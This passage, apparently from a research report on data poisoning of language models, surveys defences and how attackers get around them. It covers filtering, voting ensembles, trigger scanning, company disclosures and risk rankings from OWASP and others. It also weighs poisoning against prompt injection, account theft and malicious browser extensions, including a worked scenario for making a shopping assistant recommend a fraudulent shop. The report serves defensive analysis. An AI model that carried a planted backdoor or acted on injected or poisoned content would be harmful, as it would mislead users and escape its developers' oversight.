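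Funding is harder to trace because grants often cover several subjects. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge five grants, from funders including the Italian government, the European Union, a Sardinian foundation and Austrian ministries. None of the project names includes the word "poisoning", and the most descriptive is "Towards Machine Learning that Humans Can Trust". A competition run by NIST is a more direct sign of public investment. NIST built a large collection of models and labelled each as poisoned or clean so researchers could test their detectors.

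### Recording where data came from

The simplest defence is to keep records. When developers collect an item of training data, they note its source and date and calculate its cryptographic hash. Before training, they recalculate the hash and reject any item whose hash has changed.

Checking an item's hash works only if the item was clean when the developer recorded the hash. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered a web page since then, but the page's author may have written it to deceive. Strict checking also discards many harmless items, as Carlini and colleagues found with images.

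Records of training data are more useful after an attack. The 2022 survey includes a forensic method by Shan and others for finding which training examples an attacker poisoned. If developers know where those examples came from, they can also remove everything else from the same source before retraining. A record of what a dataset should contain can also reveal deletions, which a filter cannot detect because it examines only the data that remains.

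### Filtering before training

Most methods for cleaning data assume that poisoned examples must differ from ordinary ones, or they would have no effect on the model. The developer uses a model to turn each example into a list of numbers that represent its features. Software then groups similar examples and flags any that are far from the rest or have a different label from their neighbours. The developer removes the flagged examples and trains on what remains.

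The idea is sound, but attackers can work around it. Koh and others placed their poisoned examples close together so none looked isolated. A false claim in ordinary prose is also hard to detect because its style and subject may match thousands of legitimate pages. Filters that look for secret phrases would also miss backdoors like those in *Winter Soldier*, whose phrases never appear in the data.

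Measurements from 2026 show that ordinary quality filters do little to separate poisoned pages from clean ones. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports that filters like those for Olmo 3 removed 94.5 per cent of pages with planted comments, but also 92.8 per cent of pages with their original comments. This is hardly better than discarding pages at random, though the comparison is a little unfair because the filters were designed to find badly written pages rather than poison. Rewriting web text with a language model worked better, but mainly against secret triggers rather than biased claims.

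A filter built to find poison would face the problem that poisoned documents are so rare. Suppose a dataset has P poisoned documents and C clean ones. The filter catches a share d of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags a share f of the clean ones. Then:

share of flagged documents that are poisoned = (d × P) ÷ (d × P + f × C)

Olmo 3's midtraining mix contains 236 million documents. If 250 of them were poisoned, a hypothetical filter that caught 99 per cent of poisoned documents and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of clean ones would flag about 236,000 documents, of which only about 1 in 950 would be poisoned.

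The developer could delete all of those documents, since there are too many to investigate by hand. That would remove only 0.1 per cent of the data and leave two or three poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the October 2025 experiment. False alarms therefore do fairly little harm at this stage, at least in languages with plenty of text. The 99 per cent is the unrealistic part of the example, because the developer doesn't know the trigger or the behaviour the attacker wants.

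### Training methods that limit a few examples

Other defences are designed to reduce the effect of poisoned data that gets through. They require control of the training process, so a company that downloads a finished model cannot use them.

In an early defence, Nelson and others tested each training example's effect on accuracy and left out any that made the model noticeably worse. This is reasonable protection for a spam filter against someone trying to make it useless. It does little against a backdoor, which hardly affects accuracy, and testing billions of documents one at a time would be unworkable.

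A more ambitious method replaces one model with many. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains a small classifier on each, and lets them vote. A poisoned example is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning answer has a votes and the runner-up has b, the result is safe as long as:

number of poisoned examples < (a − b) ÷ 2

The margin is divided by two because each vote that switches sides takes one from the winner and gives one to the runner-up. If 700 classifiers vote "stop sign" and 300 vote "speed limit", an attacker needs at least 200 poisoned pictures to force a tie. This minimum is mathematically guaranteed, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

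For a language model, the guarantee would require training hundreds of weak models instead of one good one. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, the winning answer must lead by more than 500 votes, so the developer would need at least 501 models even if they always agreed. Splitting Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining data among them would give each about 12 billion, roughly the amount used to train the smallest model in the October 2025 experiment. Voting also works better for a short list of labels than for free text, because two good answers rarely match word for word.

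Differential privacy, a technique from research on protecting personal data, limits each training example's effect on a single model. The training software caps how far any example can move the weights and adds random noise, so the finished model would be much the same without that example. This protection weakens as the attacker adds more documents. The cap also applies to legitimate documents, so the model may fail to learn a true fact that appears only once or twice.

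Developers can also use regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Cinà and colleagues cite evidence that more strongly regularised classifiers resist poisoning better but are slightly less accurate on clean data. That loss may be acceptable in a spam filter, but it is harder to accept for companies that compete on test scores, particularly when they have no evidence that anyone is attacking them.

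### Searching a finished model

Scanning a finished model is the only option for many customers, because they never see the training data.

Some scanners are trained on many examples of clean and backdoored models. Researchers give all the models the same specially designed inputs and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their outputs. NIST's labelled collection is useful for this work. The scanner may miss a backdoor that differs from those in its training examples.

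Other defences try to reconstruct the trigger. The first, Neural Cleanse, introduced in 2019, searches for a pattern that makes an image classifier give the same wrong answer for a whole batch of pictures. Almost any classifier will do this if the pattern is large enough to cover the picture, but if a very small pattern is enough, it probably resembles a trigger that someone planted.

Searching for a trigger is much harder in a language model, which has no short list of wrong answers to test. There are also too many possible phrases for a scanner to try them all. The 49,136 tokens available to the models in the *Winter Soldier* experiments can form about 290 billion trillion five-token phrases. A scanner therefore needs clues from inside the model about which phrases to test.

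Finding those clues requires access to the model's weights, so people who use a commercial chatbot through its website can't look for them. Li and colleagues note that defences applied after training are usually designed for someone who has full access to the model and a small set of clean data. They add that defence is harder for models that combine text and pictures, because a defender can't know which type of input carries the trigger. An attacker can also split the trigger between the picture and the question, so that neither looks suspicious alone.

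A company that can only send queries to a model can still check the inputs. One method is to alter an input, for example by laying another picture over it, and see whether the answer changes. A normal classifier becomes uncertain, but a backdoored one may keep giving the attacker's answer because it responds only to the trigger. Sentences are harder to test this way because changing a few words can change the right answer.

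After finding a backdoor, developers still have to remove it. They can prune the parts of the network that seem responsible or train the model further on clean data. Training directly against the unwanted behaviour can also work, but a developer whose scanner detects only that something is wrong would have to guess what that behaviour is.

#### Attackers who know the defence

The survey lists four attacks that researchers designed to beat particular defences. Together they defeated two defences against general damage and six against backdoors. All three attacks aimed at backdoor defences beat Neural Cleanse.

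Those defences included some of the easiest to obtain. In June 2022 the largest software library for this research, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, offered six defences against poisoning, and attackers had already beaten four of them. Researchers tend to attack well-known methods with available code, so the four weren't necessarily worse than the other 60 or so in the survey, many of which may have survived only because nobody had tried to break them.

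Theory does not settle whether detection can work in general. Cinà and colleagues describe one result suggesting that backdoors may be impossible to detect and another showing that, for some learning problems, no backdoor can exist, but both depend on rigid assumptions. A third result shows that no defence can fully prevent attacks aimed at only part of the data, which is discouraging given Mavroudis's worry about a model that is slightly less helpful to one group of people.

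### What the companies disclose

Employees of Anthropic, Google and Meta have helped write several of the main studies of poisoning, so these companies consider the problem worth some of their researchers' time. Their published research is weaker evidence of how they protect their own products, because a company can show that 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor without revealing whether it screens its own training data for such documents.

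In one experiment, Souly and colleagues submitted poisoned examples to OpenAI's service for fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo. The service accepted them despite whatever checks OpenAI ran. The model was already old, however, and OpenAI may have changed its checks since.

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) at MIT studied what the world's largest listed companies publicly acknowledge about AI risks. They sampled the 100 largest by market value and a random 100 of the next 900. They collected 539 documents, mostly in early 2026, including an annual report from every company. A language model sorted the relevant passages into 24 risks, and people checked the results.

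The study covers data poisoning only as one of nine search terms for "AI security vulnerabilities", along with terms such as "prompt injection" and "jailbreak". Of the 100 largest companies, 15 acknowledged some risk in this category, so at most 15 can have acknowledged poisoning under that heading. Among the 1,000 largest, an estimated 2.4 per cent acknowledged a risk in the category, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 6.4. More of the top 100, 35 companies, acknowledged that others might use AI for cyberattacks or weapons.

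Nine of the 13 companies in the top 100 that build general-purpose models acknowledged security vulnerabilities in AI, compared with 16 per cent of companies that deploy it. The gap makes sense, since developers control the training data and most deployers don't. In a companion survey, experts also rated developers of general-purpose models as more responsible for this risk than deployers, at 4.7 versus 4.3 on a scale of 1 to 5.

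Saeri and colleagues quote at least two companies that mention poisoning by name, and neither is a leading developer of language models. Mastercard said in a cybersecurity report that criminals might deliberately expose a model to misleading data. GE Vernova, which makes equipment for power stations, required its suppliers to keep a catalogue of trusted data sources to protect against poisoning and backdoors. The requirement alone doesn't show whether suppliers follow it.

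Vale, a Brazilian mining company, wrote that biased information in AI training could produce disinformation about the company and harm public opinion of it. The study counts this as disinformation, so its figure for security vulnerabilities leaves out some concern about corrupted training data. Vale could be harmed by the poisoning of a system it does not own, like the firm in the 2008 spam-filter example.

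#### The leading developers

The study covers only two of the four best-known American developers of language models, Google's parent company and Meta. It omits OpenAI and Anthropic because they are not publicly traded.

The passage quoted from Meta's annual report for 2025 lists prompt injection and the theft of model weights among the risks of its AI work. The passage is abridged, so it does not show whether Meta also mentioned poisoning. The passages from the May 2024 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework set thresholds for model capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks without human help. Tests against thresholds like these measure a model's abilities, so they would not necessarily reveal a backdoor.

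Open projects such as Olmo 3 and TildeOpen LLM make it easier to see how they filter their data. Customers of closed models can see far less. Citigroup complained that most developers do not disclose their training data, which leaves users to trust what developers say about it.

#### What silence can mean

A company that says nothing about poisoning may still check its data carefully. It may think the risk is too small for an annual report, or worry that describing its filters would help attackers get past them. Saeri and colleagues argue that a company can acknowledge a weakness without explaining its defences, and note that American listed companies must already describe publicly how they manage cybersecurity risks. Their argument seems right for general statements. A developer could also publish how often it tests for poisoning without revealing what it looks for.

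Disclosure can also mislead because a company may mention a risk and do nothing about it. The researchers found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported some action to reduce AI risks, but they rarely explained which risk an action addressed. Even human reviewers often disagreed on how to classify the actions. The study therefore cannot show how many companies have a control against poisoning.

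The team invited 178 companies to correct the record, but only 16 responded, so it may well have missed some documents. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and some companies in the sample help fund the research group. The researchers say that none of these companies influenced the results.

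## Risk lists and comparison with other attacks

Annual reports reveal little about how companies weigh poisoning against other threats to AI, but several government agencies and professional bodies publish lists of attacks that include poisoning. Most of these lists don't rank the attacks, and the best-known ranking is based mainly on opinion.

### OWASP's top ten

OWASP, the non-profit that held the 2026 vote among practitioners, publishes a list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models. It released the third edition in August (OWASP, 2026). Poisoning has dropped one place in each new edition, but the entry's name and scope have also changed.

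| Edition | Rank | Name of the entry | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3rd | Training Data Poisoning | Training data |
| 2025 | 4th | Data and Model Poisoning | Data for pretraining, fine-tuning and retrieval, and tampered models from public repositories |
| 2026 | 5th | Data and Model Poisoning | Now also includes "fine-tuning subversion" |

Two security companies give the first and last of these ranks in their summaries, CrowdStrike's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications* and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, discusses the 2025 change of scope in *Defending Against Data Poisoning Attacks on LLMs*. Neither of that year's additions, retrieval poisoning and model poisoning, is data poisoning in the strict sense.

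The drop might mean that practitioners now worry less about training data than about other risks, since a broader entry should attract more votes. But related entries may have taken some of the votes. Supply-chain risks, ranked fourth in 2026, include misplaced trust in downloaded files, and retrieval weaknesses have their own entry, ranked ninth. Someone worried about a tampered model could reasonably have voted for either poisoning or the supply chain.

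"Excessive agency", which means giving an AI system more power to act than it needs, rose from sixth to third in the latest list as companies deployed AI agents. ReversingLabs, another security company, notes that this pushed supply-chain risks and poisoning down one place each. Advait Patel, who created one of OWASP's tools, said that a different entry had fallen "because everything above it got more urgent", and poisoning seems to have fallen for the same reason.

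OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* lists poisoning as a risk because it can make a model less accurate, make its output biased or offensive, or help an attacker exploit other systems that depend on the model. These are reasons to think an attack would do damage, but they don't show that attacks are common.

Until 2026, OWASP's lists were based on judgement alone. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that the risks on the first list had been purely theoretical. In the new edition, the project's leaders gave the incident records less weight than the vote because they did not want one unusual year of data to outweigh practitioners' judgement. Misinformation still rose from ninth to seventh because it was much more common in the records than voters had expected.

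Prompt injection stayed first on OWASP's list despite ranking low in the incident records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP attributes the low count to companies' defences. That may be right, but the same argument could justify a high rank for any risk with few recorded incidents. To support its explanation, OWASP would need figures on how many prompt injection attempts companies block.

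Poisoning's fifth place depends on the vote alone, and only about 29 people scored the candidate risks, according to Lambros and Wilson's analysis. With so few voters, a fall of one place means very little. Invicti describes the vote as the judgement of hundreds of practitioners, and OWASP says hundreds of experts developed the guide. Those who didn't vote may have written or reviewed the entries.

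### Lists without ranks

Vassilev and colleagues wrote the NIST taxonomy mainly to give researchers and companies shared terms for attacks. For systems that make predictions, such as image classifiers, they list poisoning as one of three main classes of attack, alongside evasion and attacks on privacy. For systems that generate text or pictures, they place it among supply-chain attacks. Because they drew on published research, an attack can be prominent in the taxonomy even if no criminal has ever tried it.

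MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods of attacking AI systems, including poisoning their training data. MITRE collects both real incidents and demonstrations by security researchers, so a method's inclusion doesn't prove that anyone has used it maliciously. One of the poisoning case studies is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, though Microsoft never explained how the attack worked.

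These lists also refer to one another. According to Invicti, OWASP's 2026 edition matches its ten risks to entries in nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and two from NIST. This helps companies that have to comply with several frameworks, but it also means that the appearance of poisoning in many of them doesn't count as that many independent pieces of evidence.

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, FBI and cybersecurity agency CISA issued *AI Data Security* with partner agencies from Britain, Australia and New Zealand. They named three main risks: weaknesses in the supply of data, maliciously modified data, and drift, in which the world changes until a model's training data no longer matches it. The list covers ways data can go wrong and does not compare attackers' methods, since drift is not an attack. For web data the agencies relied partly on research by Carlini and colleagues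 on image collections and Wikipedia. They mostly advised recording where data came from and checking that nobody had altered it.

The joint advice from six agencies shows that governments take the problem seriously, but the agencies could have issued it without having seen any attacks, since the precautions would be worth taking anyway. For example, a record of where data came from also helps a developer find ordinary errors.

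Japan's government institute for AI safety, AISI Japan, has published a more detailed catalogue, *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026). It sorts attacks into 12 types, lettered A to L, according to whether they target a model's training, files, input or output. Data poisoning is type D, but the letters are not a ranking. The institute compiled the list from academic papers and other sources, so a "known" attack is one that someone has described.

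The catalogue lists what each attack requires and what it could do. Data poisoning requires the ability to add training data and could make the model malfunction. An attacker who can also send the model many queries might extract other people's training data. Poisoning can also interfere with unlearning, in which a developer tries to remove the influence of certain examples from a trained model.

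The catalogue lists three possible effects of data poisoning and nine of prompt injection, including leaks of users' information, corrupted records and control of the whole system. For prompt injection, the attacker often needs only to send the model some text. The institute also cites 23 works on prompt injection and nine on data poisoning. Part of the difference comes from its broad definition of prompt injection, which includes a user talking a chatbot out of its safety rules.

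AISI Japan's catalogue of attacks on AI leaves out ordinary break-ins, such as a thief copying a model's files by exploiting a flaw in a company's network equipment. OWASP's list is similarly limited to risks to applications built on language models. Readers therefore can't use either one to judge whether a company should worry more about poisoned data or stolen passwords.

### Half the time in ten attempts

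The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews research for governments. Its November 2025 update, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), lists the 250-document result among its six highlights. Another highlight is that skilled attackers can still get past a model's safeguards about half the time if they have ten attempts. Advisers from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD commented on the text, but commenting did not mean they endorsed any policy.

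The figure of one half comes from tests of prompt injection on major commercial and open models. If every attempt has the same chance p of working, and one attempt does not affect the next, then:

chance of at least one success in ten attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^10

For this to equal one half, p must be about 0.067, or one success in every 15 attempts. The assumption is too simple, because some requests are much easier to get past a model than others, but it still gives an idea of how little persistence an attacker needs.

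The two highlights measure different things. One is the number of documents, 250, that the researchers put into the training data themselves. The other is the success rate of prompt injection against models that people were using. A fair comparison would include the chance that a stranger's documents reach a commercial model and still work after post-training, which nobody has measured.

In one experiment, Hu and colleagues used a rare string as the trigger, and their largest agent issued the harmful command for 1.8 per cent of test prompts in a single attempt. An attacker who can put a trigger in front of an agent can usually put an instruction there instead, which looks like the better choice because injected instructions succeed in roughly 6.7 per cent of attempts. The models and tests were very different, so the comparison is useful only for showing which attack works more often, not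 by how much. Even that could change if developers learn to block injected instructions.

It is unclear whether models are learning to resist attacks. Bengio and colleagues found that the attack success rates developers report have fallen slightly over time. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect attacks. Both could be true if developers test against older attack methods, but Wilson gave no figures.

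Bengio and colleagues also used the 250-document result to suggest that poisoning could cost far less than building and maintaining robust defences. This is plausible for writing the documents, but it leaves out the work of getting them past crawlers and filters, which Anthropic considered the attacker's main difficulty. The comparison is also uneven because it sets the cost of a single attack against the cost of defences that protect against many attackers at once.

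### Attack by attack

The table compares six ways of interfering with an AI service. In the data poisoning entries, the attacker is an outsider who targets a language model's pretraining data.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Time to take effect | Control over the result | Known use | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | A source that the developer will train on | Months | Low, and fixed before training | No confirmed case in a commercial language model | More training, or retraining from scratch |
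| Prompt injection | Text that the model will read | Seconds or days | Fairly high, but depends on the service | Documented | Delete the text, though the weakness remains |
| Retrieval poisoning | A page or file that the service looks up | Hours or days | Limited to certain subjects | Documented | Delete or block the source |
| Model stealing | Many queries, or access to the files | Depends on the method | The attacker gets a copy and changes nothing | Shown in research, and alleged between rival developers | A stolen copy cannot be recalled |
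| Malicious model file | Someone who downloads and opens it | Immediate | High, if the file runs the attacker's program | Security firms have found such files in public repositories | Remove the file and clean the computer |
| Account breach | A password or a hijacked session | Immediate | High, and easy to change | Very common | Lock the account and undo the changes |

An attacker could publish the same web page for data poisoning or retrieval poisoning, so the access needed for the two can look almost identical. But retrieval poisoning only requires the page to appear in the service's search results, while data poisoning requires it to be online when a crawler visits, get through the filters and influence the model despite billions of other pages in the training data.

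A malicious model file can do two kinds of harm. AISI Japan lists the harm under model poisoning if the model itself misbehaves, and under code injection if opening the file runs a hidden program. A code injection attacker already controls the victim's computer, so the quality of the model hardly matters to them. OWASP includes hidden malware in its entry on poisoning, although none of the defences against poisoned training data would stop it.

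Data poisoning and other attacks are becoming more alike in how hard they are to repair. Invicti warns that an instruction saved in an assistant's memory or in a company's retrieval files can affect every later conversation that draws on it. An operator can still delete the instruction without retraining the model, but has to find it first.

One attack can also make another easier or harder. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, cite experiments in which poisoning made it easier to tell whether a particular record was in the training data, and one in which a backdoor made the model harder to steal by querying it. A company that tests for each attack separately could miss the first effect.

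### Three ways to promote a fraudulent seller

Suppose a criminal runs an online shop that takes payment for heaters but never delivers them. The criminal wants a popular shopping assistant to recommend the shop.

One option is to poison the assistant's training data by spreading praise for the shop across the web, but the available evidence suggests this would work poorly. In the study of planted comments by Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, the poison made up 0.1 per cent of the training tokens, yet ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the largest model's bias towards a company. No small shop could plant anywhere near that share of a commercial model's data.

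An unknown shop might have one advantage over the large companies in that study, because nothing else in the training data would contradict the praise. But customers who want a heater won't mention the shop's name, so the model would have to introduce it unprompted. Sun, Suri and colleagues got models to insert a chosen item this way with only ten poisoned examples, but they put those examples directly into a small fine-tuning set.

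Time is another problem. Suppose, with an invented figure, that banks and customers' complaints give the shop a 40 per cent chance of closing each month. Its chance of surviving the six months until a new model comes out would be:

0.6^6 ≈ 0.05, or about 5 per cent

The criminal could avoid this by spreading the name first and opening the shop only after the model's release. They would then have to wait months without knowing whether the poison had reached the model, and start again if it had not.

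The second option is to plant a false recommendation where the assistant looks things up. The Cornell simulation suggests that one sentence on a popular page can be enough. The criminal could check the assistant's answers the same day and try another page if nothing had changed. A moderator might delete the sentence, and the assistant's operator could block the page, but the criminal may need only a few days of sales.

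The third is to break into the account of someone who manages the assistant and change its instructions. This gives the criminal the most control, because they can name the shop directly and replace it with another when it closes. They are also most likely to be caught this way, since the company's logs may record who changed the instructions and when. Staff can restore the old version as soon as they notice the change.

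The second option is probably the most attractive for this criminal, and the first is clearly the worst. A dishonest manufacturer with an established brand might choose differently, because the brand will still exist when the next model comes out. Praise that enters a widely used base model could also influence many assistants at once, including those that never search the web.

### Easier routes and lasting damage

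In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues argued that attackers in practice mostly use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security teams have therefore not prioritized the elaborate attacks in research papers. Many of those attacks use gradients, which are calculations that show how to change an input or a training example for the greatest effect.

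The argument is strong for poisoned images that an attacker must calculate pixel by pixel, but weaker for poisoned text. The October 2025 experiment made its documents without such calculations, and anyone can publish a web page. If real attackers avoid poisoning language models, the more likely reasons are the delay and the uncertainty.

In *Beware EviLLM* (2026), Ryu, Chung and colleagues at Georgia Tech and the data company Snowflake studied how a criminal could get a chatbot to write insecure code for an unsuspecting user. They considered poisoning a poor method because the attacker needs some control over the training data, the developer may clean the poison out, and the attacker can't change the bad behaviour once the data is in place. They instead demonstrated two attacks that don't alter the model, one through a stolen account and one through a malicious browser extension. Both let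 the attacker change the chatbot's behaviour at any time.

Criminals already use both methods for other purposes. The researchers cite Cisco's security team, which found that 26 per cent of the incidents it handled in 2023 involved valid accounts, and a campaign of malicious browser extensions that affected at least 3.2 million people. These figures are much better evidence of what attackers do than a laboratory success rate, but they cover all kinds of crime and do not show that anyone has used the methods against a coding assistant.

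Ryu and colleagues also tested whether people would notice flaws that a compromised version of ChatGPT added to code. They gave 21 participants, most of them graduate students with security training, programming tasks to do with it, and 17 did not detect the flaws. The study was small and took place in a laboratory, where nobody else reviewed the code, so the failure rate could be lower in a company. The finding would also apply to poisoning, because users would see the same insecure code whatever caused the chatbot to write it.

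They overstate two objections to poisoning. They call it "very vulnerable to data-cleansing", but ordinary quality filters removed planted comments barely more often than genuine ones. Poisoning is also more flexible than they suggest, because an attacker could keep replacing the program that Hu and colleagues' backdoor made an agent download.

Researchers who take poisoning more seriously usually emphasise how hard it is to find and remove. A bank that discovers a stolen password can reset it in minutes, but a developer who suspects a backdoor may not know what triggers it, when the data was poisoned or which other products contain the same weights.

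A poisoned model could also affect everyone who uses it, while a stolen customer account affects one customer. The advantage in scale is smaller over some other attacks, because a malicious browser extension can reach millions of people and a stolen administrator's account may control a whole service. But unlike a backdoor in a model, an extension leaves something on each computer for security software to find.

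Both sides can be right, because they are mostly talking about different attackers. Easier attacks matter most to criminals who want money soon and don't care how they get it. They matter less to a government that wants access to a rival's systems in two years, or to an employee who can already open the training files and may find poisoning easy.

Poisoning will also become more attractive by comparison if companies make accounts harder to steal and prompt injection harder to carry out, even if poisoning itself gets no easier. Attackers would probably turn to retrieval poisoning first, since it is quick and needs little skill.

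Some precautions work against several of these attacks. OWASP's main advice in 2026 was to assume that a model will sometimes be fooled and to limit the damage it can do. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells login software, told ReversingLabs that he would spend less on hardening a model's inputs and more on restricting what its agents can reach. An agent without access to a password file cannot leak it, whether the attacker uses an injected instruction, a stolen account or a backdoor. But these limits do not prevent bad advice, such as a shopping assistant's recommendation of a fraudulent seller, which requires no special permissions.
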